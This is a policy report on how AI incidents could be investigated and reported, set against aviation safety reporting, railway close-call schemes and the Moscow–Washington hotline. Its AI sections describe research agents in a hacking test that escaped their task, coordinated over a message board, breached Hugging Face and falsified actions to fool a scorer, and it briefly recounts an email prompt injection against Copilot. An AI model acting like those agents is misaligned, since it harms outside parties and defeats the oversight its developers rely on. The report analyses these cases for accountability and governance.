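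OpenAI reports an experiment of this kind, using a test it built to measure how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its public products. This is good evidence that the setting matters, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered the rate.

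The original test was also large enough to allow comparisons without reruns. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. These are correlations, but accident investigators rarely have hundreds of comparable cases from a single week.

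After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible for most of the activity, so the outside researchers could not run the most obvious experiment, which was to test that model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. There were good security reasons for this, but it was like a manufacturer keeping an identical, flyable aircraft locked in a hangar during a crash investigation.

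Rerunning a single agent would also leave out much of what happened. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack after others had posted a working method, so an investigator would have to supply the recorded messages or restart the whole group, which might then behave differently. The investigator would also need a realistic imitation of Hugging Face, since nobody could let the agents attack the real one.

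### Which records investigators need

Ezell and colleagues set out what an investigator should look for and which records would reveal it. They adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where analysts trace an accident back from the final error to the conditions that produced it. Their framework divides factors into system, contextual and cognitive. "Cognitive" refers to visible flaws in an agent's actions, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. The table applies the framework, which predates the breach, to the findings about July.

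| Factor | What it covers | Example from the July breach | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training and design choices that stay the same from one use to the next | Training that sometimes rewarded cheating | Training documents, change logs, access to the model |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | Impossible tasks; messages from other agents | Prompts, records of tool use, outside material the agent read |
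| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The mistaken belief that the scorer read transcripts | Chain of thought, responses and actions |

Each factor requires a different fix. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. Better detection might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

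To rerun an incident, investigators need the exact version of the model, the software around it and settings such as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in the model's output. Ezell and colleagues propose putting the less sensitive details in every incident report. Developers would keep the rest, including full logs with timestamps, and give it to investigators on request. For a serious incident, they could also give investigators supervised access to the model. The July transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times.

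How long developers keep the records also matters. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep records for a standard period, extend it when someone opens an investigation, and store records longer for agents in riskier settings. They cite Anthropic's default of 30 days for users' inputs and outputs. If OpenAI had applied a 30-day limit to its internal training runs, it would have lost the transcripts from mid-May, when agents first left each other messages, weeks before the breach showed why they mattered. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so an incident there might leave no transcript to examine.

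The framework from Ezell and colleagues covers the agent and its surroundings in detail, but a manager's decision to let a worrying test continue does not fit easily into any of its three categories. A standard aviation scheme they describe has a place for such decisions, since the top two of its four levels are organisational influences and unsafe supervision.

### What an investigator could establish today

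An investigator with complete logs could establish the sequence of events in most incidents. The main steps of the July incident are clear, and evidence from the victim supports them. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The logs need to be stored where the agents cannot reach them, and this will become more important as models get better at tampering.

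Investigators can establish only part of the technical mechanism. They can identify conditions that made the behaviour more likely, such as impossible tasks, long running times and a channel between agents. These findings would support useful recommendations, starting with removing the impossible tasks. It is much harder to establish why training produced a model that responded to those conditions by attacking another company. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased during training, and that the model had sometimes been rewarded for them. Those rewards are a plausible explanation, but a proper test would mean training a similar model without them and comparing the two.

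Aviation investigations do not always meet that standard either. The NTSB issued a probable cause for the TWA Flight 800 accident without determining for certain what ignited the fuel vapour. Investigators of an AI incident could reasonably do the same if they stated which parts of their explanation came from experiments and which from the model's own account.

Organisational causes are the least scientifically difficult to establish, because the evidence comes from interviews, emails and meeting records, as it does after a crash. Yet they are the least known causes of the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to earlier warning signs, and OpenAI's report lists several. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led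 staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. It made repairs and restarted the tests two days later.

OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It doesn't explain why the May warning did not reach them, or why the responders let the run continue in June after linking the alert to agents using an improvised message board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI had reflected very little on its decision-making and safety culture. A companion post, *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, pointed out that the company had published none of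 its employees' reasoning. Under the agreement with METR, the outside researchers could not pursue these questions, which an investigator with subpoena power could have asked the on-call staff in the first week.

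## Confidential reporting in aviation and incident reporting in AI law

An investigator can question a company's on-call staff only after someone outside the company learns that something went wrong. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because it was the victim, but a near miss has no victim to report it.

In the United States, the FAA and NASA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) after a 1974 crash at a place where another airline's crew had narrowly avoided crashing six weeks earlier. The system has since received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

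### How the ASRS handles a report

Anyone can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026, nearly half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). In many of them, people report their own mistakes. One private pilot described straying half a mile into restricted airspace near Monterey for about a minute, after turning to stay within gliding distance of land. No controller had called about it, so the regulator might never have known.

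The reports go to NASA because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence and NASA cannot. The FAA launched the programme in 1975 but soon asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports, expecting that people would send more if the regulator never saw the originals. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Reports are confidential unless they concern a crime or an accident. Analysts look for these first and forward them with the names still attached, sending reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA.

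Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may telephone the reporter to clear up details. The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything in the text that could identify the people involved. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff then destroy the original and put selected reports into a public database. NASA therefore cannot later disclose the reporter's name.

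The returned strip is also the reporter's protection. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar data, it may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
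- the person can prove that they reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known of it.

This gives a pilot who has just made a mistake a selfish reason to report it quickly.

When a report points to a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, with names removed, to whoever can fix it. Urgent cases go out as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices. Staff also discuss some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. In 2023 an alert about confusing taxiway markings led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted cross in a better position. NASA issued 35 alerts in June 2026, or about one for every 340 reports.

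NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In a report NASA published in August 2026, a controller begged for changes to an approach at Teterboro, New Jersey, where small aircraft cross the path of descending jets. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote. Most reports also go unchecked. The FAA warns that no one investigates them except through the alerts, so they can help identify hazards but are a poor measure of how common those hazards are.

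Most reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now come through airlines rather than directly from pilots. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates about 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 from their own reporting schemes. In about 85 per cent of cases, the reporter will therefore have told their employer first. The ASRS now depends heavily on airlines whose staff are already willing to admit mistakes internally, and a new AI scheme would not start with that advantage.

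### Four kinds of disclosure that AI proposals combine

Confidential reporting is voluntary, and the person who reports a mistake has often made it. Mandatory reporting is a legal duty, usually on a company, to tell an authority about serious events. A pilot who files with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) must still make any report that other rules require. A public database collects accounts from anyone, often from the news. Whistleblowers typically accuse their own employer, and they need protection from dismissal more than a waiver of penalties.

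In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Croxton and colleagues for a voluntary hub that would accept reports from companies, researchers and the public, and give the public access to some of the data. Contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and employees would have legal protection from retaliation. Companies that agreed to share redacted versions of their reports would get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's. Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year, whereas NASA spends about $3 million processing reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

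A single office can do all this, but the functions can conflict. A company may hesitate to report a near miss to an office that also collects accusations from its employees. Croxton and colleagues recognise this danger and say that staff should minimise retribution against organisations that report voluntarily, but they do not explain how. Caroline Jeanmarie, director of US AI governance at the non-profit The Future Society, suggests a clearer division in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), with mandatory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary reports for near misses. Aviation divides reporting in a similar way.

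### What AI laws and bills require

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main ones and find that they differ chiefly over near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes alleged "near harm". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, limits an incident to events that led to actual harm, and the EU's AI Act does the same for a "serious incident". (Croxton and colleagues get round this by also collecting what the OECD calls "hazards".)

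California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, "critical safety incident", and lists four kinds. Three require harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth, a model deceiving its developer, can cover an event that caused no harm. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition.

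| Law or proposal | Status | Can it cover an event without harm? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enacted | Only if the model deceived its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Same as California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Enacted; duties for high-risk systems postponed | No | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
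| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House, 25 June 2026 | Yes | 7 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, 23 July 2026 | Yes | 72 hours |
| Croxton and colleagues' hub | Proposal, June 2024 | Yes | None, because reporting is voluntary |

Article 73 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in courts or education. The EU has postponed the obligations for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The reporting duty may therefore have little practical effect before then.

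The two federal bills would cover much more than the state laws. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would make companies tell the Commerce Department when a model tries to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, when someone gains unauthorised access to its weights, or when an incident involves a possible biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber threat. In the most serious cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

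The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would require reports of unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer and loss of control, even if they caused no harm. The bill would also override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and members would then have to reintroduce them.

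The confidentiality rules in these laws protect companies' information more than the people who report incidents. California exempts the reports from its public-records law. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel open to developers and members of the public, but it omits the whistleblower protections that its sponsors included in an earlier draft, so an engineer could still lose their job for using the channel. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even though the federal government is best placed to act on it.

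### Whether SB 53 covered the July breach

Arnold and Llerena also examined whether SB 53 covers the Hugging Face breach, using the facts that were public in July. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the three categories that require harm. The fourth applies only if a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and did so in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

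Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the incident counted as deception. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but perhaps they had just used every available means to finish the task, and no public account showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The falsified actions that Wijk and colleagues reported in August strengthen the case for deception, but a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that fooling an automated scorer does not subvert a developer's "monitoring".

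The requirement about evaluations is easier to meet. The breach happened during a test of hacking ability, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company.

They consider catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage somewhat, and a breach that hurt nobody falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. This seems right, and the August evidence does not change the conclusion much because that evidence mainly concerns deception.

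Arnold and Llerena identify a flaw in the law's design. The state wants a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer and how dangerous that was, but the duty to report arises only if the answers are already known. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety measures. By contrast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping disclosure rules can burden companies while producing little useful information. He prefers to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The two views are compatible if minor events require only a short notice and serious ones require a full account, roughly as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

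Even a clear duty to report would have achieved little in July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, less than 15 days after the attack began and so within California's normal 15-day deadline. SB 53 also requires little beyond the date and a short summary. The public learned far more from the report that OpenAI chose to publish in August.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the breach as a loss of control, unless regulators or courts read that phrase narrowly. But it too requires very little detail in reports, at least until the government writes further rules, and it does not let the official who receives them investigate.

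### What happened when railways and hospitals copied the ASRS

American railways are the best test of whether the ASRS works outside aviation, because the Federal Railroad Administration copied it closely. Employees report a "close call" to an outside body, now NASA, which removes the names. A team from the unions, management and the regulator then looks for causes and recommends remedies. Employees who report are protected from discipline.

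*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) covers the first four sites, each over five years. Two were freight sites (Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific) and two were passenger sites (New Jersey Transit and Amtrak). The study was quasi-experimental. It compared safety records over time and between sites, but sites were not assigned to the programme at random. Derailments fell by 20 to 41 per cent at three of the four sites, although not every fall was statistically significant. Injuries fell at one site, and surveys found a better safety culture at all four. Even so, no dedicated freight railway remained in the programme by the end of the study.

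Later evidence is weaker. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, compared accident rates at participating and non-participating railways. Participants did better in some cases, but not consistently from year to year, and the comparison could not separate the programme's effect from that of other safety measures. The researchers also classified 232 remedies railways had adopted. Only 15.5 per cent were engineering changes, while 43.5 per cent were administrative or organisational changes, which are often quicker to make. Few railways kept formal records of whether a remedy worked.

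In March 2023, all the largest freight railways promised to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) reports that, in one railway's trial among engineers and conductors at three terminals, employees doubted both the confidentiality and the protection from discipline. Their reports often lacked the detail that the review teams needed. The trial was planned to last 12 months, and the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so employees had some reason to wait and see whether this one would last. The data cover only the first nine months, and trust may have grown since.

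Scale is another difference. NASA expects about 4,000 railway reports a year, against 126,000 from aviation. Since NASA handles both, a trusted receiver cannot be enough by itself to bring in reports on aviation's scale.

Medicine has also copied aviation, though usually without an outside body to receive reports. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospitals' own systems had captured about 14 per cent of the cases of harm that reviewers found in Medicare patients' records. Staff often had not thought of the event as something to report. This is evidence about voluntary reporting within an employer, not about a faithful copy of the ASRS, but most AI developers have nothing closer to the ASRS than an internal system of this kind.

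### Whether AI meets aviation's conditions

The ASRS draws on a very large number of people across many employers, and NASA notes that its reports come from individuals, not businesses. The AI laws place the duty on companies, and few companies build frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would contain roughly five, so removing names may not hide who reported. Multer and colleagues found that confidentiality was already a problem at smaller railways. A report about an unreleased model that broke into a well-known website would identify the model's developer almost immediately.

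An AI reporting scheme could more closely resemble aviation's by inviting reports from individual engineers, evaluators and business customers. Croxton and colleagues point out that employees of OpenAI and Google have already become whistleblowers. This shows that some insiders will speak up when they believe their employer is acting unsafely, but routine reporting depends on people admitting their own errors when they have no grievance.

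Pilots also share the danger they report, since a pilot who reports a confusing approach may have to fly it again next week. An AI engineer who notices a weak test environment usually faces no such danger, and in July much of the harm fell on another company. Engineers do have some stake, since the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Companies also have a collective interest in reporting. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that without good safety statistics the public will blame the whole industry for its least responsible member. But each company would still benefit most if its competitors reported their incidents and it did not.

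A neutral receiver is easier to arrange. Croxton and colleagues would use the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but does not enforce them, just as NASA does not enforce aviation rules. They give good reasons, including NIST's experience running a database of software flaws. However, NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. NASA has no such connection to the FAA. If the bill passed, an AI hub would be safer in another department, or behind a legal barrier that kept reporters' names from the Secretary.

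### Liability and candour

Low legal exposure is the condition AI is least likely to meet. Railways illustrate the difficulty. Under a 1908 law, an injured railway worker can recover damages only by proving that the railway was negligent, and the amount depends on each side's share of the blame. Ranney and colleagues explain that this gave both workers and managers a strong financial reason to accuse each other, which discouraged open discussion of why accidents happened.

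AI developers now face a similar problem. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July breach, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends largely on what OpenAI knew beforehand, and the fullest public account of that is the company's own August report, which describes warning signs from May and June. Even if California can prove its case without the report, lawyers at other companies may well advise them to publish less after the next incident.

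Jeanmarie had already replied to this worry in December 2025. She argued that a company accused of negligence has to show that it acted reasonably, and that one that took part in industry-wide monitoring, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements has documents to prove it. In the same article, Thierer expressed the view that reporting could invite lawsuits, and that this would make a reporting rule hard to adopt.

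Jeanmarie's argument is sound for a company that fixes the hazards it reports, but if the company leaves a hazard unfixed, the same documents would help the plaintiff. Companies do not know in advance whether they will fix what they report, particularly with AI, where a fix may not exist. A cautious lawyer might therefore still prefer not to report, unless the law makes reporting less risky.

The aviation rules suggest how a law could protect companies that report AI near misses. The FAA's waiver of penalties would not protect an airline from a private lawsuit, but NASA destroys the original reports, which leaves little for a plaintiff to demand from NASA. Congress could give reports of AI near misses the same treatment and also bar plaintiffs from using them as evidence, as it does with the NTSB's reports. Plaintiffs could still obtain the company's own logs and emails, so the rule would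 protect reporting without hiding the underlying facts.

Neither such a rule nor a faithful copy of the ASRS would have shielded OpenAI in July. The ASRS does not keep reports of crimes or accidents confidential, and an intrusion into another company's servers would probably count as one or the other. The warning signs in May and June, before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed, are much closer to what aviation protects. A confidential channel would have been most useful then, if an engineer who saw the agents' message board had trusted the channel enough to file a report.

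## The Moscow–Washington hotline and its use in later crises

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a delay of hours in communication could have led to war, whereas a confidential safety report can still be useful if it takes days to reach someone who can act on it. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a conciliatory letter that reached the American embassy in Moscow at about 9:45 a.m. Washington time, but the State Department did not have the whole text until about 9 p.m. A second letter contradicted the first, and President Kennedy's advisers had to guess what Moscow wanted. Khrushchev eventually broadcast a reply on Radio Moscow because diplomats would have taken too long to deliver it, according to *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020).

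*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the idea of a direct line to an unsuccessful proposal in 1958. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States proposed a link on 12 December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. The two governments signed an agreement in Geneva on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

The *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) establishes the hotline for "use in time of emergency" and requires each government to keep its own end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. It does not oblige a leader to send or answer a message. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step".

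### How the line worked

The hotline carried text between teleprinters in the two capitals, although people still picture a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and translated what it received. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Operators encrypted messages with one-time tapes of random characters, with identical copies held at both ends. An outsider without the tape could not read a message or easily forge one.

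Operators tested the line every hour with harmless text, according to Today in History's *Red Phone Connects Superpowers*. Otherwise, the two sides used it only for New Year's greetings until June 1967. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learned this, he had the line extended to the White House, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*.

The two governments later replaced the hotline's technology. In 1971 they agreed to use satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which let the leaders exchange maps and charts. The line has carried email since 2008. Another 1971 agreement called for each side to use the line to give notice of military activities, such as missile launches, that the other might misunderstand.

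In September 1987 the two governments also agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, an idea three US senators had proposed in 1982. Officials at the centers, rather than the leaders, exchange routine notices about missiles and other weapons.

### The Six-Day War, June 1967

The hotline's first real use came on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Jordan and Syria. At 7:59 a.m. Washington received a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who urged President Johnson to restrain Israel. The two leaders had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, or 19 by Simon and Simon's count.

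In a 1968 State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson recalled that the American hotline operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin. They were told "Comrade Kosygin", so Johnson's first message began that way, and the Russians wondered whether he was making fun of them.

On 6 June Egypt alleged that American carrier aircraft had joined the attack. Johnson denied it in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* and asked Kosygin to correct the Egyptians, since Moscow knew where the carriers were. Soviet ships had been following them since 2 June. Kosygin then told Egypt's ambassador that Johnson had given a personal assurance and that Soviet intelligence had noticed nothing unusual. The denial probably helped, but Kosygin could also check it against Soviet intelligence.

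The same message proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces. It arrived in Moscow at 10:43 a.m. Washington time, and Kosygin's answer did not leave until 6:07 p.m. The hotline's speed was little help because the Soviet government could not keep up with its own ambassador to the United Nations, who by then had agreed to a ceasefire without withdrawal. Thompson thought Kosygin wanted to get away from that text, and that the Americans would probably have accepted withdrawal if the Soviets had held out for it.

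Two days later Israeli forces torpedoed an American ship, the USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. American carriers launched aircraft, and Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that they were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt within about an hour. Thompson considered this a very successful use of the line because it prevented a misunderstanding that could have led to war, and he said it made a big impression on the Russians.

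The documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* support a more modest assessment. An American official telephoned the same news to the Soviet embassy at 10:15 a.m., an hour before Johnson's message went out at 11:17. The message also omitted that the pilots' orders had allowed them to use force to protect the ship. The fleet recalled the pilots before Kosygin could have done much about the flight, and none of the documents shows that Moscow was preparing to respond to it.

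The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria. Kosygin warned that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would act on its own, by military means if necessary. The times recorded in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show how fast the line was:

| Step | Washington time |
|---|---|
| Moscow sends Kosygin's warning | 8:48 a.m. |
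| Washington receives it | 8:52 |
| Johnson has a rough translation | 9:05 |
| Johnson approves a reply | 9:30 |
| Washington sends the reply | 9:39 |
| Moscow sends Kosygin's next message | 9:44 |

Kosygin's warning affected American decisions. In *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director Richard Helms described the meeting in the White House Situation Room to Saunders. One official left early to press Israel's ambassador for a ceasefire. Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean, knowing that Soviet submarines would report it, but he sent a calm reply over the hotline and made no threats in it.

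It is less clear whether that reply changed anything in Moscow, because the fighting was already ending. Miller notes that Israel had by then finished capturing the Golan Heights and was prepared to stop.

### The wars of 1971 and 1973

The evidence that the hotline helped during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan is thin. National security adviser Henry Kissinger and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure", as Kissinger put it in a memoir that Miller quotes. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, credits the line with helping to keep the war from becoming a global one. Kissinger's remark is evidence that the White House sent a message, but not that the message influenced Soviet policy.

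In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, exchanged 30 messages that month, but only eight went over the hotline, because ordinary diplomatic channels had become faster. Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October, when Israel kept fighting after a ceasefire negotiated by the superpowers. Nixon promised to enforce the agreement and accepted a second UN resolution despite reservations about its wording. This is some evidence that the hotline had an effect, although Simon and Simon point out that there were many other pressures.

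The next day Brezhnev threatened, in a message sent outside the hotline, to send Soviet troops alone if the Americans would not join them. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces worldwide. On 26 October, after the worst of the confrontation had passed, Brezhnev used the hotline again to complain about the alert and ask Nixon to keep his promises. Nixon answered twice within hours, the second time to report that Israel had let a supply convoy through to a surrounded Egyptian army.

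### Carter's messages and the warning of 2016

President Carter started six exchanges with Brezhnev in four years. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) counts none of the six as a crisis that might have led to nuclear war between the superpowers.

| Date | Subject | What Carter sent | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1977 | Arms control talks | A hopeful reply to an angry letter | Brezhnev answered more calmly, through ordinary channels |
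| October 1978 | Civil war in Lebanon | A request to influence Syria | Brezhnev offered to cooperate and asked Carter to restrain Israel |
| February 1979 | China's invasion of Vietnam | An appeal for restraint | Brezhnev told Carter to address China |
| September 1979 | Soviet brigade in Cuba | Pressure to remove it | Brezhnev refused |
| December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | A demand to withdraw, with a threat to relations | Brezhnev rejected it |
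| December 1980 | Unrest in Poland | Notice of a public statement and a warning against using force | Brezhnev did not reply |

Soviet troops stayed out of Poland, but Carter issued the same warning publicly, so nobody can credit the private message alone with keeping them out. There is no good evidence that the line changed a policy in the other five exchanges. While negotiating the original agreement, the United States had held that the two sides should generally reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline*. Carter's first message, about arms control talks, did not meet that standard. It alarmed the Soviets, who privately asked the Americans not to use the line that way again.

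President Obama's reported 2016 warning to President Putin about interference in the American election is poor evidence for the value of the leaders' hotline. Simon and Simon's 2020 article repeats a newspaper report that Obama used the nuclear "red phone". But Miller lists a separate hotline for cyber incidents, which the two countries had set up in 2013, and a warning about hacking more probably went over that line.

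### Three views of what the line achieved

The traditional view is that the hotline prevents war by preventing misunderstandings. Kennedy justified it this way, and Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow wrote after the Liberty exchange that this was one reason the link existed. The messages of 6 and 8 June 1967 fit this view best, because in each one a leader explained military movements that the other leader might have misunderstood. Both times, though, Moscow also had the information from another source.

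Simon and Simon think the hotline is useful mainly as a symbol of trust. If speed were all that mattered, they argue, leaders should have stopped using it once other channels became faster. In their account, a leader who chooses the hotline signals an intention to cooperate and invites the other to do the same. Simon and Simon expect this to work only if both leaders see a crisis and keep their exchange private, and to matter most if the leaders do not already trust each other. Their best evidence is the change in Kosygin's tone, from threats in an ordinary letter on 27 May 1967 to appeals for joint action when he used the hotline on 5 June.

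However, a war began between those two messages, and the Soviet Union's allies were losing it, which gave Kosygin other reasons to seek help. Simon and Simon also hold that acting as if one trusts someone looks the same as really trusting them. This makes it hard to find evidence that would distinguish their theory from an explanation based on self-interest alone. They acknowledge that they had few Soviet sources and studied only two crises, both of which ended peacefully.

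Miller thinks the hotline can calm a crisis or inflame it, depending on what leaders send. Kosygin sent a warning over it in 1967 that McNamara summarized as "if you want war, you will get war". Leaders can also ignore the line, as they did in the tense weeks before the Six-Day War that year. Miller still thinks it is worth having as cheap insurance.

This last view fits the record best. It explains both the threats of 1967 and 1979 and the reassurances, and it doesn't assume that the line prevented a war. The superpowers have not faced another direct confrontation like the one over Cuba, so they have never needed the line for its original purpose.

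### What a working hotline needs

A similar hotline, such as one between the United States and China for AI incidents, would depend on the same conditions that made the Moscow–Washington hotline's limited successes possible.

A hotline is much less useful when the danger comes from a party that is not on it. The Moscow–Washington hotline connected two governments that could each stop their own forces. Johnson could recall American aircraft in the Mediterranean, and Kosygin could hold back Soviet troops. Neither government could simply order Israel to stop, and in both 1967 and 1973 Israel's continued advance damaged the leaders' confidence in each other more than anything they wrote.

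The recipient must also know who sent a message. The encryption tapes largely confirmed the sender, yet in 1967 the Soviets still asked more than once whether Johnson was at the machine. Authentication does not show whether a message is true. Kosygin judged that partly from Soviet ships that could see the American carriers.

The hotline helps only if both leaders want to avoid the same outcome. In 1967 and 1973, they feared that their allies would drag them into a nuclear war, so each had reason to believe the other wanted a ceasefire. In 1979, the leaders shared no such fear over Cuba or Afghanistan. Brezhnev thought the Americans had invented the Cuban crisis and that Afghanistan was none of Carter's business.

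Finally, leaders must have time to read a message, decide and reply. On the morning of 10 June 1967, Johnson sent his answer 51 minutes after Kosygin sent his warning. That was fast enough for a war in which armies took hours to advance, but a missile fired from one superpower at the other would have landed in about 30 minutes.

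## The proposed US–China line for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for AI incidents. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" late on 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day in almost the same words but used the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

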